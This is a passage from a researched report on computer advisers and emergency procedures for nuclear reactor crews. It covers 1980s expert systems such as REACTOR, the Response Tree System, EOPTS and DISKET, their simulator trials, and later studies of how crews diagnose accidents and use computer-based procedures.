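According to AERB, errors of diagnosis and planning depend more on the time available than errors in carrying out a plan, because working out an unfamiliar situation takes thought. Fixation also makes diagnosis and planning errors harder to recover from, so the crews that would gain most from a diagnosis on a screen may also be the most likely to reject it.

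How much stress a situation causes depends partly on how people judge it. Laumann and Rasmussen describe a model in which a person notices a threat, weighs it and forms an expectation of coping or failing, which then affects how they think and act. Practice can change that expectation. A meta-analysis of work experience that they cite found that performance was most strongly linked to how often people had done a task, or to their experience of that particular task. Years in the job were a poorer guide, and an operator with twenty years' service may never have practised the accident in progress.

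### What simulators have measured

The best direct evidence on time comes from the Operator Reliability Experiments, run in the 1980s by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body. According to Boring and Gertman, the researchers observed crews from six plants making 117 kinds of response in simulators and gathered more than a thousand data points. They recorded how long crews took to respond after the signal that called for action.

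The results fit a simple model based on the crews' median response time and how widely their times spread around it. If the median crew at a pressurised water reactor responds to an alarm in ten minutes and the plant allows twenty, about 11% of crews would be too late, given the average spread for that kind of response. If an adviser cut the median to five minutes and the spread stayed the same, fewer than 1% would be. With a spread at the top of the measured range, the figures would be about 22% and 6%. An adviser that helps typical crews but leaves a few others very slow would therefore do less good than its effect on the median suggests.

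The model predicts only whether crews respond in time. A crew that promptly takes the wrong action counts as a success, so the percentages are not full error probabilities. Boring and Gertman also warn that the method is too optimistic where time is not the main problem.

The experiments supported the effect of time, but not the adjustments that an earlier version of the model had made to the median for stress, experience and the quality of the displays. Either these conditions matter less than analysts had thought, or the simulators did not vary them enough to show an effect. For stress, the second explanation is at least as likely, because the crews knew they were in no danger.

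Later experiments for the NRC measured workload, meaning how demanding people find a task, with methods that included questionnaires and recordings of heart and brain activity. Researchers at the University of Central Florida used students trained on a simplified control-room simulator, and subsequent work included former operators. The students generally found watching a gauge for changes more demanding than checking a value or operating a control, which makes steady monitoring a good task to give a computer. But workload is only one source of stress, and students using a simulator don't face the fear that a crew may feel during a real accident.

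### Simulated and real danger

Simulators cannot make a crew believe that people may die. Laumann and Rasmussen propose separate levels for stress caused by a perceived threat. At the moderate level, operators fear that a mistake will harm their self-esteem or professional standing. At the high level, they think their own lives and others' are in danger, and at the extreme level the danger is immediate, as in a control-room fire. A licensing examination in a simulator can produce moderate stress. Ethical limits keep researchers from going much further, and staged emergencies like Berkun's would be very hard to justify now.

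The NRC has described human response in severe accidents as extremely difficult to measure. Operators' ability to adapt and correct their own errors makes them valuable in an emergency, but also harder to predict than machines.

Simulator results could overstate or understate how well real crews would perform. Crews in a simulator expect an accident, while a real one may begin at four in the morning after months of routine, which would make simulated crews look too good. But a real crew may have more help and take more care because the consequences are real. Comparing how long crews take over the same task in both settings provides a partial check. Xing and colleagues collected such times for closing off a damaged steam generator after a tube rupture, one of the few serious accidents that real crews have faced several times. This comparison tests whether simulator timings are realistic for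 a familiar accident, but not how crews would behave if they thought the core was melting.

The lack of real danger in a simulator matters less when testing an adviser if the same crews work both with and without the adviser, since it affects both conditions. The comparison could still mislead if fear changes how people use advice. A frightened crew might never look at the screen, or might follow the advice without the checks they would make in a simulator.

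## The first expert-system advisers and their trials, 1982 to 1992

William Nelson, an engineer at the national laboratory in Idaho, was among the first to propose an expert system for reactor accidents. In *REACTOR*, Nelson (1982) compared a control-room crew to a doctor. A healthy reactor needs little care, but in an emergency the crew must diagnose the problem quickly and treat it correctly, and a mistake in either can have severe consequences. The comparison was natural because some of the best-known expert systems of the time diagnosed diseases. Nelson's program, also called REACTOR, was still under development. Over the next nine years, researchers in Idaho, Taiwan and Norway tested similar advisers with working operators.

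### How rules lead to a diagnosis

To apply an expert system's rules, a separate program compares them with the plant's readings. It adds each conclusion to its list of facts, then goes through the rules again until nothing new follows. Three simplified rules can separate a pipe break from a steam generator tube rupture:

1. If pressure in the core loop is falling and the safety injection pumps are running, the loop is losing water.
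2. If the loop is losing water and pressure in the containment is rising, a pipe has broken inside the containment.
3. If the loop is losing water and radiation is high in a steam line, a tube has broken in the steam generator on that line.

Suppose the loop pressure is falling, the pumps are running, radiation is high in steam line B and the containment is normal. Only rule 1 applies on the first pass, so the program records that the loop is losing water. With that fact on the list, rule 3 applies on the second pass and identifies steam generator B. If an operator doubts the answer, the program can display the two rules it used and the readings that satisfied them.

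Expert systems are limited by their rules, which contain only what specialists already believe. A specialist writing rules before 1979 would probably have described a leak as the procedures at Three Mile Island did, and the computer would have missed the leak there for the same reason the crew did.

Nelson therefore gave REACTOR two strategies. The event-oriented strategy matched the readings to a known accident, as in the example. The function-oriented strategy started from something the plant must keep doing, such as supplying the core with water, and looked for a way to restore it whatever the cause of the failure. It used a diagram that Nelson called a response tree.

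### A response tree with a failed pump

A response tree lists the ways to restore a safety function in order of preference, along with the parts each one needs. The small tree below is for a made-up plant whose core needs water while the loop is still at high pressure.

| Order | Way to inject water | Parts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pump A through line 1 | Pump A, valve 1, switchboard A |
| 2 | Pump B through line 2 | Pump B, valve 2, switchboard B |
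| 3 | Pump B through a cross-connection into line 1 | Pump B, cross valve, valve 1, switchboards A and B |
| 4 | Lower the loop's pressure through a relief valve, then use low-pressure pump C | Relief valve, pump C, switchboard B |

All the pumps draw on one storage tank, and all the valves start closed. Switchboard A powers pump A, valve 1 and the cross valve. A way of injecting water is available only if every part of it works, and the computer recommends the highest available one on the list.

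If the motor of pump A burns out, the computer rules out the first way and recommends starting pump B and opening valve 2. If valve 2 then jams, it recommends opening the cross valve and valve 1 so that pump B can feed line 1.

Now suppose that pump A stopped because switchboard A lost power, and valve 2 jams as before. The cross valve and valve 1 have no power either, so the computer goes straight to the relief valve and pump C. A crew that had noticed only the dead pump might waste several minutes trying the cross-connection. The tree is most useful for failures in the systems that support a pump, such as its power or cooling water, which are easy to overlook.

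The plant in the example has ten parts, counting the tank. If each part can work or fail, there are 1,024 combinations. The four lines of the tree cover all of them, so nobody has to write a rule for each combination, and the crew does not have to know why the loop lost water.

A response tree still depends on correct information about every part. A misleading valve signal like the one at Three Mile Island could lead the computer to recommend a blocked path. The designer also fixes the order of preference in advance. Opening a relief valve, for example, lets water out of the loop, and whether that is wise may depend on circumstances the designer did not consider.

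### The Idaho experiments

The Idaho laboratory built a prototype, the Response Tree System, and the NRC paid for experiments with it as part of a wider study of control-room displays. According to *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators* (1984), the prototype worked out the condition of a reactor system after an accident and recommended corrective actions on colour screens. Operators controlled it with a transparent touch panel, and a computer simulation of the plant supplied the readings.

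*Response tree evaluation* reports the 1983 experiment, in which the laboratory gave 28 reactor operators a simulated reactor with a rising temperature. To stop the rise, they had to line up the valves and pumps of a piping system to inject coolant, even though some components or their support systems had failed. The operators who had the response tree did no better than those who did not.

This task was close to ideal for the aid, since a response tree is designed to find a working path through damaged equipment. One possible explanation is that trained operators could already find a path from the panel, so the computer gave them an answer they were about to reach anyway. Reading the screen and working the touch panel also took time. But 28 people is a small number for such a comparison. If the laboratory divided them equally, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a benefit only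 if the average operator with the aid did better than about 85% of those without it. The result therefore makes a dramatic benefit unlikely, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

The laboratory then enhanced the aid and named the new version the automated response tree system, presumably because the computer did more of the evaluation. A 1985 report with the same main title, *Response tree evaluation*, describes a controlled experiment with this version, again using trained reactor operators, and compares the quantitative results with those of 1983. Neither its summary nor that of *Experimental applications of an expert system to operator problem solving*, which covers both experiments, gives the direction of the results. The second experiment therefore cannot be counted here as evidence for or against the aid.

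The people who had built such a system had a clearer view of how operators used it. In 1988 Nelson and his colleague Harold Blackman described an evaluation of computerised procedures for a low-pressure injection system, the same type of task as in the response-tree work. The operators tended to believe the computer even when it was wrong. Some kept trying to carry out a recommendation after equipment failures had made it impossible. Operators reported that they thought less and merely turned switches when the computer selected the procedure.

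These observations may help explain how an aid that gives correct answers can fail to improve results. The operators gain the information the computer provides but contribute less of their own knowledge, including things the computer cannot detect. Blackman and Nelson wanted operators trained in how the system reached its decisions, so that they could check its recommendations and take over when it failed.

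### The EPRI procedure tracker

The Electric Power Research Institute's (EPRI) expert system, the Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS), used the plant's readings to suggest which emergency procedures applied and tracked the steps operators took. It did not try to name the accident. The version for boiling water reactors had 601 rules and took in 380 readings every eight seconds, according to *Verification of EPRI's nuclear power plant Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS)*.

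In *Testing an expert system*, Spurgin, Orvis and colleagues (1988) described how they measured control-room crews' responses to simulated accidents with and without EOPTS. The main trial took place at the training simulator of the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan. In the first phase, three crews used EOPTS and three used paper flowcharts in four accident scenarios. In the second phase, six crews used EOPTS and six used flowcharts. All the participants were professional operators, but they had little experience with either EOPTS or the flowcharts.

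The results, published in 1990, were far better than those from Idaho. The typical crew with EOPTS responded faster in 16 of the 18 actions with complete timings, and the overall reduction in response time was about 75%. Response times also varied less from crew to crew. In two of the six scenarios, however, the crews with EOPTS were slightly slower.

Crews using flowcharts made about twice as many errors as crews using the computer-based EOPTS. They failed to correct 65% of their errors, compared with 27% for the EOPTS crews, and so left about five times as many errors uncorrected.

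The error counts favoured the computer, though. The testers defined an error as a departure from the path that EOPTS specified, and they told the crews using EOPTS to follow it word for word. The other crews had no such instruction and could not see the path the testers judged them against. The testers could therefore have counted an error when an operator sensibly looked ahead or took steps in another order.

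One set of measurements avoids this problem because it concerns the plant itself. In a loss-of-coolant accident that produced hydrogen, the gas in the chamber around the reactor vessel peaked at an average of 5.9% for crews with EOPTS and 8.8% for crews with flowcharts. Hydrogen can burn in air from about 4%. The top of the fuel was above the water for an average of 92.5 seconds with EOPTS and 325 seconds without it. This is the best evidence from the period that an adviser can improve the outcome of an accident, but it comes from a single scenario with few crews. The testers published no comparable plant measurements for the other scenarios.

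Different crews used EOPTS and the flowcharts, so some of the gap may also reflect differences in skill between the crews. Inexperience may explain more of it, since the flowchart crews improved considerably between the two phases. One crew studied its flowcharts beforehand and set up the plant computer to display the readings they required, and it responded about as fast as the crews with EOPTS. Preparation and an ordinary display could therefore achieve some of what the expert system did.

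EOPTS also changed how the crew worked during the trial. Supervisors tended to follow the accident on its screen alone and look less at other displays. The operators at the panels, who could not see the screen, worried that they no longer knew where the crew was in the procedure. The most common source of error changed from misread instructions with flowcharts to communication between the supervisor and the panel operators with EOPTS. One supervisor twice gave the order to start the system that rapidly lowers the reactor's pressure, because the screen was slow to show that the system had already started.

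Another trial reported in 1990 suggests that moving procedures from paper to a screen is not enough to improve operators' performance. At the Halden Reactor Project, an international research centre in Norway, fourteen operators handled simulated disturbances with either paper procedures or a computerised manual called COPMA. Those using COPMA took longer to find the right procedure, and the two groups did not differ significantly in errors or in how well they controlled the plant. One explanation from Halden was that the operators did not yet trust the computer and spent time double-checking it. Unlike a manual on a screen, EOPTS also worked out which instructions applied, and its testers thought its main benefit was helping operators interpret the procedures' logic correctly.

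### DISKET and the narrower search

In the spring of 1991, Halden tested DISKET (Diagnosis System Using Knowledge Engineering Technique), a rule-based adviser that the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute had developed to identify faults. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes how nuclear plant operators diagnosed disturbances with and without DISKET in a full-scope simulator of a pressurised water reactor.

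Operators made better diagnoses with DISKET. They also went directly towards an explanation and considered a narrow range of evidence, while operators without it searched more widely and with less focus.

A narrow search is efficient if the right fault is on the computer's list. Experienced operators also narrow their search, and don't examine every panel once they recognise a tube rupture. But if no specialist wrote rules for the fault, or a sensor is faulty, the evidence against the diagnosis may be on a panel the operator has stopped checking. At Three Mile Island, the crew needed someone to look beyond the accepted explanation, and an adviser that narrows everyone's search would make that less likely to happen.

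The experiment therefore suggests that DISKET should help with accidents like those in its rules, which are the most likely ones, but could do harm in an accident that nobody foresaw. An average over familiar faults would show only the benefit. Later experiments examined the danger more directly by giving operators deliberately wrong advice.

### The critics and the builders

The best-known criticism of such machines came from outside the nuclear trials, in a 1987 paper by Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods. *Human interaction with an "intelligent" machine* examines how technicians used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system chose the tests, and the technician carried them out and entered the results until there was enough information to identify the fault. In this arrangement the person mainly gathers data and in principle needs little understanding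 of the problem.

In practice, some of the machine's instructions left out details that the technicians had to fill in. When a technician made a mistake, or the equipment was in an unusual condition that the rules did not cover, the machine kept requesting irrelevant tests until the technician noticed the problem and found a way to redirect it. Technicians who passively followed the machine's instructions spent more time on unproductive paths and reached more dead ends than those who kept working on the problem themselves.

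Roth, Bennett and Woods concluded that the usual design, in which the machine produces a finished answer, was wrong because the person could only accept or reject the answer and had little chance to learn what they needed to know to choose. They argued that designers should treat the person and the computer as one system and build tools that help the person solve the problem. On this view, an adviser for a reactor crew might show which readings fit each possible fault, or what would follow from opening a valve, and leave the diagnosis to the crew.

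Woods and Roth did not object to artificial intelligence itself. Woods, Roth and Pople (1987), in *Cognitive Environment Simulation*, described a program for the NRC that imitated how operators explain an accident and decide what to do, including how they become fixated. Analysts could use it to look for accidents that would mislead a crew and to examine proposed decision aids. The program concentrated on wrong intentions because these can defeat several safety systems at once. An operator who has misread the plant may deliberately switch off pumps that back each other up. A crew that believes an adviser's wrong diagnosis could do the same.

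Builders of nuclear advisers had a good answer to part of this criticism. The Response Tree System and EOPTS took their readings directly from the plant or simulator, so operators did not have to gather data for the computer as the technicians did. Unlike a technician with one broken machine, a crew in an accident has too many readings and instructions to keep in mind. Spurgin and his colleague Parviz Moieni argued in 1993 that computers make up for people's limited short-term memory, and that people and computers together can be more reliable than either alone. The Kuosheng results are consistent with that.

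The builders had also never proposed putting the computer in charge. The IAEA's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), which reported on an October 1988 meeting in Vienna, ruled out using expert systems to replace people fully or giving them authority over people.

An adviser that reads the instruments itself still needs people to rescue it. It cannot detect the position of a valve with no sensor and has no access to what a worker has just reported by telephone, so somebody has to notice when its advice no longer makes sense. Blackman and Nelson's operators, who kept trying to carry out impossible recommendations, behaved much like the passive technicians. Blackman and Nelson prescribed better training, while Roth, Bennett and Woods would have changed the machine. Training costs less, but it requires a crew under stress to stay sceptical of a system that is nearly always right.

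Nelson later studied the same difficulty in aircraft, with Byers and other colleagues. *Lessons Learned from Pilot Errors Using Automated Systems in Advanced Technology Aircraft* reported that cockpit automation reduced pilots' workload mainly when it was already low, such as during a long cruise. An adviser that reduced reactor operators' workload mainly in quiet periods would be of little use to them in an accident.

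### Why few systems reached control rooms

The first obstacle was the work of writing the rules. Rule 1 in the example above is wrong because a break in a steam line can also make the pressure fall and the injection pumps start. The break cools the loop so fast that the water shrinks, although none has leaked out. A specialist would have to add a condition to the rule, then check that the new version still worked with all the rules that depend on it. One system published in 1988 had 70 rules and covered only upsets involving a single control system in Babcock & Wilcox reactors. Plants also differ, so each owner needs its own version and has to revise it whenever the equipment or procedures change.

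The system also needs its readings in electronic form, but many control rooms of the period had gauges that were not connected to a computer. Smith's doctoral thesis, *The Feasibility of Developing a Computer Based Expert System*, examined whether one plant's information system could support a rule-based aid for emergency procedures.

Rules that are correct separately can give bad advice together, and there are too many combinations to test them all. EOPTS had 601 rules, which makes 180,300 pairs. The safety reports for American plants analyse about twenty standard accidents and upsets. Testing each of these with each of the 380 readings wrong in turn would take 7,600 runs, and testing them with every pair of readings wrong would take about 1.4 million. A computer can do many runs without a crew, but an engineer still has to decide what the right advice would have been in each. Unusual combinations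 are the least likely to be tested, and they are also the ones a crew would most want help with.

Developers did not always take ordinary precautions. Specialists who met in Vienna in 1988 complained of a "casual approach to system development" that they considered unjustified. They thought the nuclear industry might accept expert systems only if there were adequate ways to show that the software was sound, and they recommended realistic demonstrations, on full-scope simulators where possible.

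The NRC and EPRI jointly paid for guidance on verifying and validating expert systems. Verification checks that a program does what its specification requires, and validation tests the finished system in realistic situations. In *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software*, Mirsky, Hayes and Miller (1995) surveyed the nuclear industry for one part of the project and collected 39 examples of how engineers had validated software. They found no standard, regulation or guideline on how many test scenarios to use or which kinds.

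Mirsky and colleagues therefore wrote their own selection rules. They sorted scenarios into types and ranked them, putting those from real plants first and those from experimental test facilities second. The number of scenarios depended on the software's importance to safety, the range of situations it covered and whether it was new or a revision. They tried the method on two expert systems and found that it worked, but an experienced nuclear engineer still had to make the final choice. They saw no reason to treat expert systems differently from other software at this stage, since the tests check what software does regardless of how it is built.

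An owner who had paid for all this testing would still have needed simulator trials with crews. By 1992 the published trials had produced one null result, one large but doubtful improvement, and one improvement with a worrying side effect. These results made a weak case for a costly system that a regulator would also have to examine.

Meanwhile, plants had a cheaper remedy in the symptom-based procedures they wrote after Three Mile Island. Like Nelson's function-oriented strategy, these did not require the crew to identify the accident first. Once a crew had a tested set of written instructions for restoring each safety function, an expert system could add only speed and bookkeeping, or a diagnosis that the crew no longer needed as urgently. The procedures were also on paper, so crews could still use them if the computer failed.

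The systems that reached plants mostly helped crews use these procedures. Mirsky and colleagues report that the Kuosheng plant installed a verified and validated version of EOPTS, a system for selecting and following emergency procedures. The plant had introduced it gradually, first to help instructors follow what crews did on the simulator, then as a training tool and finally as an aid during simulated accidents. Checking the system also exposed several errors in the paper procedures.

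Operators at the Beznau plant in Switzerland began training in 1997 with Compro, a system that combines procedures with control-room displays. According to NS Energy, the Swiss regulator approved it for the main control room in 2000, and Beznau was the first plant to use it fully for emergency procedures. American plants were slower to adopt computer-based procedures. Le Blanc, Oxstrand and Waicosky (2012) wrote in *Requirements for Computer Based-Procedures for Nuclear Power Plant Field Operators* that these were still not in wide use there after almost thirty years of research.

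## Emergency procedures, and what crews do when the procedures do not fit

Under the symptom-based procedures that plants wrote after Three Mile Island, operators act on instrument readings to protect the core and the containment, whatever has failed. Owners of Westinghouse reactors, a common pressurised water design, had a user's guide to their procedures by September 1983.

### A tube rupture, step by step

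After any emergency shutdown, the operators follow the same entry procedure, whose checks lead them to one of several recovery procedures. Meanwhile, the shift technical advisor monitors a set of safety functions. Kang and Lee list six in *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs*: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, keeping the loop intact, keeping the containment intact, and keeping enough water in the loop. Each function has a chart that ends in a colour from green to red. If a function turns red, the crew switches to a procedure for restoring it.

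In a steam generator tube rupture, the crew's work runs roughly as follows:

1. The crew confirms that the reactor and turbine have stopped, that the plant has power and that the injection pumps are running.
2. An operator reads the pressure in each steam generator. An uncontrolled fall would suggest a broken steam or feedwater pipe, which has its own procedure.
3. An operator reads the radiation monitors on the steam side. If one is high, the crew turns to the tube rupture procedure. If not, it checks the containment for signs of a pipe break.
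4. The crew finds the steam generator with high radiation or an unexplained rise in water level, and closes it off.
5. The crew cools the loop by releasing steam from the undamaged generators, so that the water will not boil when the pressure comes down.
6. The crew lowers the pressure in the loop towards that of the damaged generator, which slows the leak.
7. The crew stops the injection pumps, which would otherwise push the pressure back up, and balances the two pressures until the leak stops.

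The operators make a diagnosis, but the procedure breaks it into yes-or-no checks on single readings. If they get a check wrong, following the safety function charts still protects the core.

The conditions for stopping the pumps in step 7 show how much this changed. The water must be well below its boiling point, the loop pressure must be steady or rising, and the pressuriser must hold some water. At Three Mile Island at 4:05, the pressuriser level would have met its condition, but the pressure was falling, so a crew following this rule would have left the pumps on even if they didn't know about the open valve.

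A computer's diagnosis could still matter for a tube rupture, because a crew that misses the rupture may keep the core covered while radioactive water escapes through the damaged steam generator. This risk is one reason to keep recovery procedures for particular accidents. Kang and Lee describe the present system as a mixture of the two kinds of procedure.

### Thirty-eight hard cases

In the early 1990s it was unclear whether crews needed to do more than read these procedures and carry out the steps. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) examined this question at two American plants. Up to 11 crews at each plant handled two simulated accidents during their regular training, which gave 38 usable cases. The researchers filmed the crews and noted every action the crews took that no step had called for.

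In one accident, water leaked from the high-pressure loop into the residual heat removal system, low-pressure piping that cools the reactor after shutdown and runs partly outside the containment. A relief valve on that piping discharged into a tank inside the containment, and the tank burst. Radiation in the containment then led the crews to the procedure for a pipe break there, although the actual problem was elsewhere.

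At the first plant, the crews reached a step for identifying and isolating the leak, but it gave no method. All 11 consulted the piping diagrams. Eight found a single explanation for the symptoms inside and outside the containment, two decided that there were two separate leaks, and one identified the right system but only a vague problem in it. Much depended on noticing an alarm for high pressure in the low-pressure piping, which came just before the shutdown. All five crews that noticed it checked related readings, while five of the six that missed it also missed those readings. One crew recovered by listing everything that drains into the burst tank and then going back through the alarm printout.

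Ten crews thought of closing a valve that might stop the leak. Six closed it at once, some after checking that this would do no harm. Four waited, three of them because no procedure told them to close it.

The second plant did have a procedure for this kind of leak, but eight of its nine crews could not reach it by following the steps. Six went past the check for radiation in the neighbouring building before any radiation had appeared there, two took a route that skipped the check, and the rules gave none of them a way to return to it. Three of the eight fetched the leak procedure anyway because they had worked out that they needed it.

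One crew was caught in a loop between two procedures. Pressure rose slightly with the pumps on, which was the signal to turn them off, and then fell, which was the signal to return to the first procedure and turn them on again. The second time through, the shift technical advisor proposed leaving the pumps off, so that falling pressure would take the crew past the exit to the second procedure and on to cooling the plant. An expert on the procedures later said he would rather restart the pumps and ignore the exit. Both solutions require someone who knows why the steps are there. Another supervisor spotted a mistake in the procedure text that would have sent a crew with no radiation in its steam lines to the tube rupture procedure.

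In the other accident, the steam generators lost all their feedwater. While trying to restore it, the crews had to open a relief valve on the pressuriser and close it again. The valve leaked, although the indicator showed it closed. Pressure fell while the pressuriser level rose, as in 1979.

Five of the eight crews at the first plant worked out where the leak was. One of them looked for a single cause and shut the backup valve before the drain tank burst. Another crew saw the same signs but dealt with them one at a time and never connected them. Its supervisor told the rest of the crew that there was "something we can't account for" but that cooling the core was not yet in danger. A note in the procedure allowed crews to start the injection pumps themselves if conditions degraded. Most crews thought they had to wait for a definite limit, such as the water level in the reactor vessel falling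 to 40% on the gauge. One crew still had not recognised a leak when the level was down to 76%.

At the second plant, crews restored the feedwater and returned to their earlier procedure, which included steps that would have cut it off again. The people who wrote the guidelines had foreseen this and left it to the operators' judgement. All eight crews that reached those steps refused to close the feedwater valves. Seven crews reached a step for starting the injection pumps if the pressure was below about 126 bar, and all of them skipped it, reasoning that their own rapid cooling had lowered the pressure. Five were right, but in the other two cases the relief valve was still leaking.

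Roth and colleagues found that crews in all four versions of the accidents had the problem of separating the effects of their own actions from those of a new fault. They reported that about 10% of crews misjudged the cause in each version. That figure understates the errors in the feedwater accident at the first plant, where three of eight crews missed the leak. The procedures would eventually have led even these crews to protect the core, though with less margin.

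In the leak accidents, some crews split up, with one group continuing through the procedure while the other looked for the leak. These crews began cooling the plant after 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated between the two jobs. The crews chose their own way of working, so the difference may have arisen because better crews were more likely to split up.

One response is to write better procedures. Later guidelines added the missing link to the leak procedure at the first plant. But the second plant already had such a link, and it didn't help because of the timing of the accident. Roth and colleagues concluded that no set of procedures can anticipate every sequence, so operators must understand the plant and the purpose of each step. Their evidence supports this, but they designed the accidents to be awkward, so it cannot show how often real accidents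 are.

### The same accident, easy and hard

A later experiment at Halden, the International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study, measured how much an awkward accident sequence affects crew performance. Fourteen crews handled an easy and a hard version of a tube rupture, and specialists using various methods of estimating human error predicted the results without seeing them.

In the easy version, the radiation monitors showed which steam generator was damaged. The crews took about 10 to 21 minutes to identify and close it off, and all but one met the researchers' 20-minute limit. The hard version began with a steam line break. Valves closed automatically to contain the break. Those closures and some failed monitors left the crews without the radiation readings that normally reveal a tube rupture, so they had to notice instead that the water level in one generator was rising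 too fast. They took about 20 to 45 minutes, and half missed a 25-minute limit.

The crews were trained and had the same procedures in both versions. The procedure's main check for a tube rupture relies on a radiation reading. When that reading was missing, crews had to diagnose the rupture themselves, and some took more than twice as long as others.

The hard version ended with another relief valve that failed to close fully. Seven crews had an indicator that correctly showed it open, and all seven ordered the backup valve closed within five minutes. The other seven had an indicator that wrongly showed it closed, and none of them gave the order in time. The plant showed other signs of a leak, but five minutes was too short for the crews to find them and doubt the indicator.

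The specialists' estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and no method was clearly the best. The experiment had 14 crews, too few to test small error probabilities, so it is more useful for showing which tasks are hard. The missed limits did not mean that a real core would have melted.

### When the first explanation is nearly right

*Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) re-examines recordings of five licensed crews, made at Halden in 2014, to study why crews miss a second fault. In the first of two accidents, a small leak began in steam generator 2, and eight minutes later a larger one began in generator 3 and grew into a complete tube rupture. The large leak hid the small one because radiation from a badly leaking generator can register on its neighbours' monitors, an effect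 operators call "shine", so the leak in generator 3 could explain a high reading on generator 2.

Two of the five crews found both leaks. One kept asking which "generator or generators" had ruptured, sent for samples and made sure it got the results. The other found out only when a field operator, played by the experimenters, decided to ring the control room. Two more crews sent someone to take samples but never followed up. In the fifth, two members repeatedly suggested testing generator 2, but the supervisor disagreed and the crew did not pursue the idea.

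Some crews first blamed generator 2 and attributed the reading on generator 3 to shine, then switched the two explanations. They still assumed that only one generator was damaged.

Andersen and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. They also suggest that the procedures made the bias worse. All five crews tried to get samples at first, and four stopped after entering the emergency procedures, which did not require samples. This is plausible, but the re-analysis was exploratory and had no crews working without procedures for comparison. The crews may also have stopped because they were busy. Their belief in "one generator, plus shine" was also reasonable, since it had been true for the first part of the accident.

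The second accident was a leak into the residual heat removal system, much like the one Roth and colleagues had used. Two crews worked hard to find the leaks, although no step required it, and they moved through the procedures about as fast as the other crews. One of them got the best overall score, 4.0 out of 5. The other, the crew that had done so well with the two generators, found the leak in the heat removal system but cooled the plant badly and averaged only 2.5. Looking beyond the procedure helped both crews understand the accident, but they still had to handle the rest of the work.

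### Procedures on a screen

Putting procedures on a computer can take over some of that work. The Electric Power Research Institute distinguishes levels by how much the computer does:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| Paper | Nothing |
| Electronic | Displays the text, with links between procedures |
| Computer-based | Also displays the readings for each step, and may work out whether they meet its conditions |
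| Computer-based with automation | Also carries out a series of steps once an operator authorises it |

*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared the first three levels. Twenty students of nuclear engineering and related subjects, none of whom had operated a plant, each handled a simulated tube rupture at all three levels in random order. Once in each run, the experimenters froze the screens and asked the student what the plant was doing and what would happen next.

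The students performed better with more automation. Compared with paper procedures, their scores were 6.6 points higher with electronic procedures and 21.9 points higher with computer-based ones. They also reported less workload. However, only physical demand differed significantly when the six parts of the workload questionnaire were taken separately, so much of the reduction may have come from less searching and switching between screens.

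The students' situation awareness score was 0.165 lower with computer-based procedures than with paper ones, or about 17 percentage points if the score is the share of questions answered correctly. They noticed less of what the plant was doing and were worse at predicting its behaviour, but their understanding of the readings hardly changed. Qing and colleagues think the students using the computer watched the procedure screen, where it had collected the relevant readings, and neglected the other displays. The supervisors who used EOPTS at Kuosheng had done the same.

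The procedure fitted this accident, so students who knew less about the plant could still control it better by following the steps. The lost awareness would matter in an accident like the ones Roth and colleagues devised, where the important reading is on a display that no step mentions. Qing and colleagues did not test such a case. Licensed operators working as a crew might monitor the plant better than a student working alone, so the size of the decline in awareness is a poor guide to what would happen in a real control room.

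### Steps that appear and disappear

Most computer-based procedures still follow the order of the paper version, and operators have to read past many steps that do not apply. Kang and Lee analysed the procedures for a small training simulator and found that 19 of the 22 steps in the entry procedure were tasks common to most of the other procedures.

The Emergency Guidance Intelligent System breaks the procedures into blocks of tasks, checks the plant's readings continuously, and displays only the blocks whose conditions the plant currently meets. Two other displays help the operator keep track of the plant as a whole. One gives each safety function a score from 0 to 100, so the operator can see a gradual decline before a colour-coded indicator would change. The other shows how a fault in one system may affect the rest. In a simulated loss-of-coolant accident, operation took less time with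 the system than with conventional procedures.

A system like this could have solved one problem from 1994. The crews at the second plant passed the check for radiation too early and could not return to it. A computer that kept repeating the check could have offered them the leak procedure as soon as the radiation appeared.

It could also have hidden the step they needed. Suppose a relief valve is leaking while its indicator shows it closed. If the computer relies on that indicator, it could leave out the step for closing the backup valve. On paper the step is still there, and an operator puzzled by the falling pressure may come across it. Roth and colleagues observed that crews looked ahead, went back to earlier steps and consulted other procedures in parallel, all of which is harder if the computer hides parts of the procedures. A designer could reduce the danger by letting operators open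 the hidden steps and see which reading ruled each one out.

Diagnosis also introduces the same risk. Kang and Lee assume that a separate AI program identifies the accident reliably, and they describe its answer as supplementary information for the operator. But they also leave the procedures' diagnostic steps to an automated module, and the diagnosis determines which tasks belong to a particular accident. If the system worked that way in a plant, a wrong diagnosis could give the crew the wrong tasks and remove the right ones. A symptom-based procedure is meant to protect the crew from that error. Their test cannot show whether the system preserves this protection, because it used a single loss-of-coolant accident that was correctly identified.

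### The work that remains for an adviser

Where the procedure fits, computer-based procedures already do much of the bookkeeping that an adviser could offer, without any machine learning.

It is harder to notice when the procedure no longer accounts for what the plant is doing. In the feedwater accident, crews needed to know how far their own cooling should have lowered the pressure. A computer with a model of the plant could calculate that from the valves they had opened and the pumps they had started, then display the gap between expected and actual pressure. A growing gap would suggest a second fault, even if the computer could not identify it. Roth and colleagues recommended aids that help crews separate known influences from unexpected ones, and others that show the side effects of an action before the crew takes it.

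There is a little evidence that a computer can do the first of these sooner than people. Roth and colleagues report an earlier comparison between human crews and Cognitive Environment Simulation, the program that imitates operators' reasoning, on two versions of the leak into the heat removal system. The program used the same evidence as the crews and its reasoning was similar, but it detected disturbances earlier and followed up their consequences more thoroughly. This result is promising but only a demonstration, because each version was tested with just one crew of two instructors.

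An adviser that only names the accident would not help with most of this work. In the accident with two damaged steam generators, the crews had already correctly diagnosed a tube rupture. They needed a reason to keep testing generator 2 after finding the larger leak in generator 3.

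## Neural networks that identify accidents, from the 1990s to today

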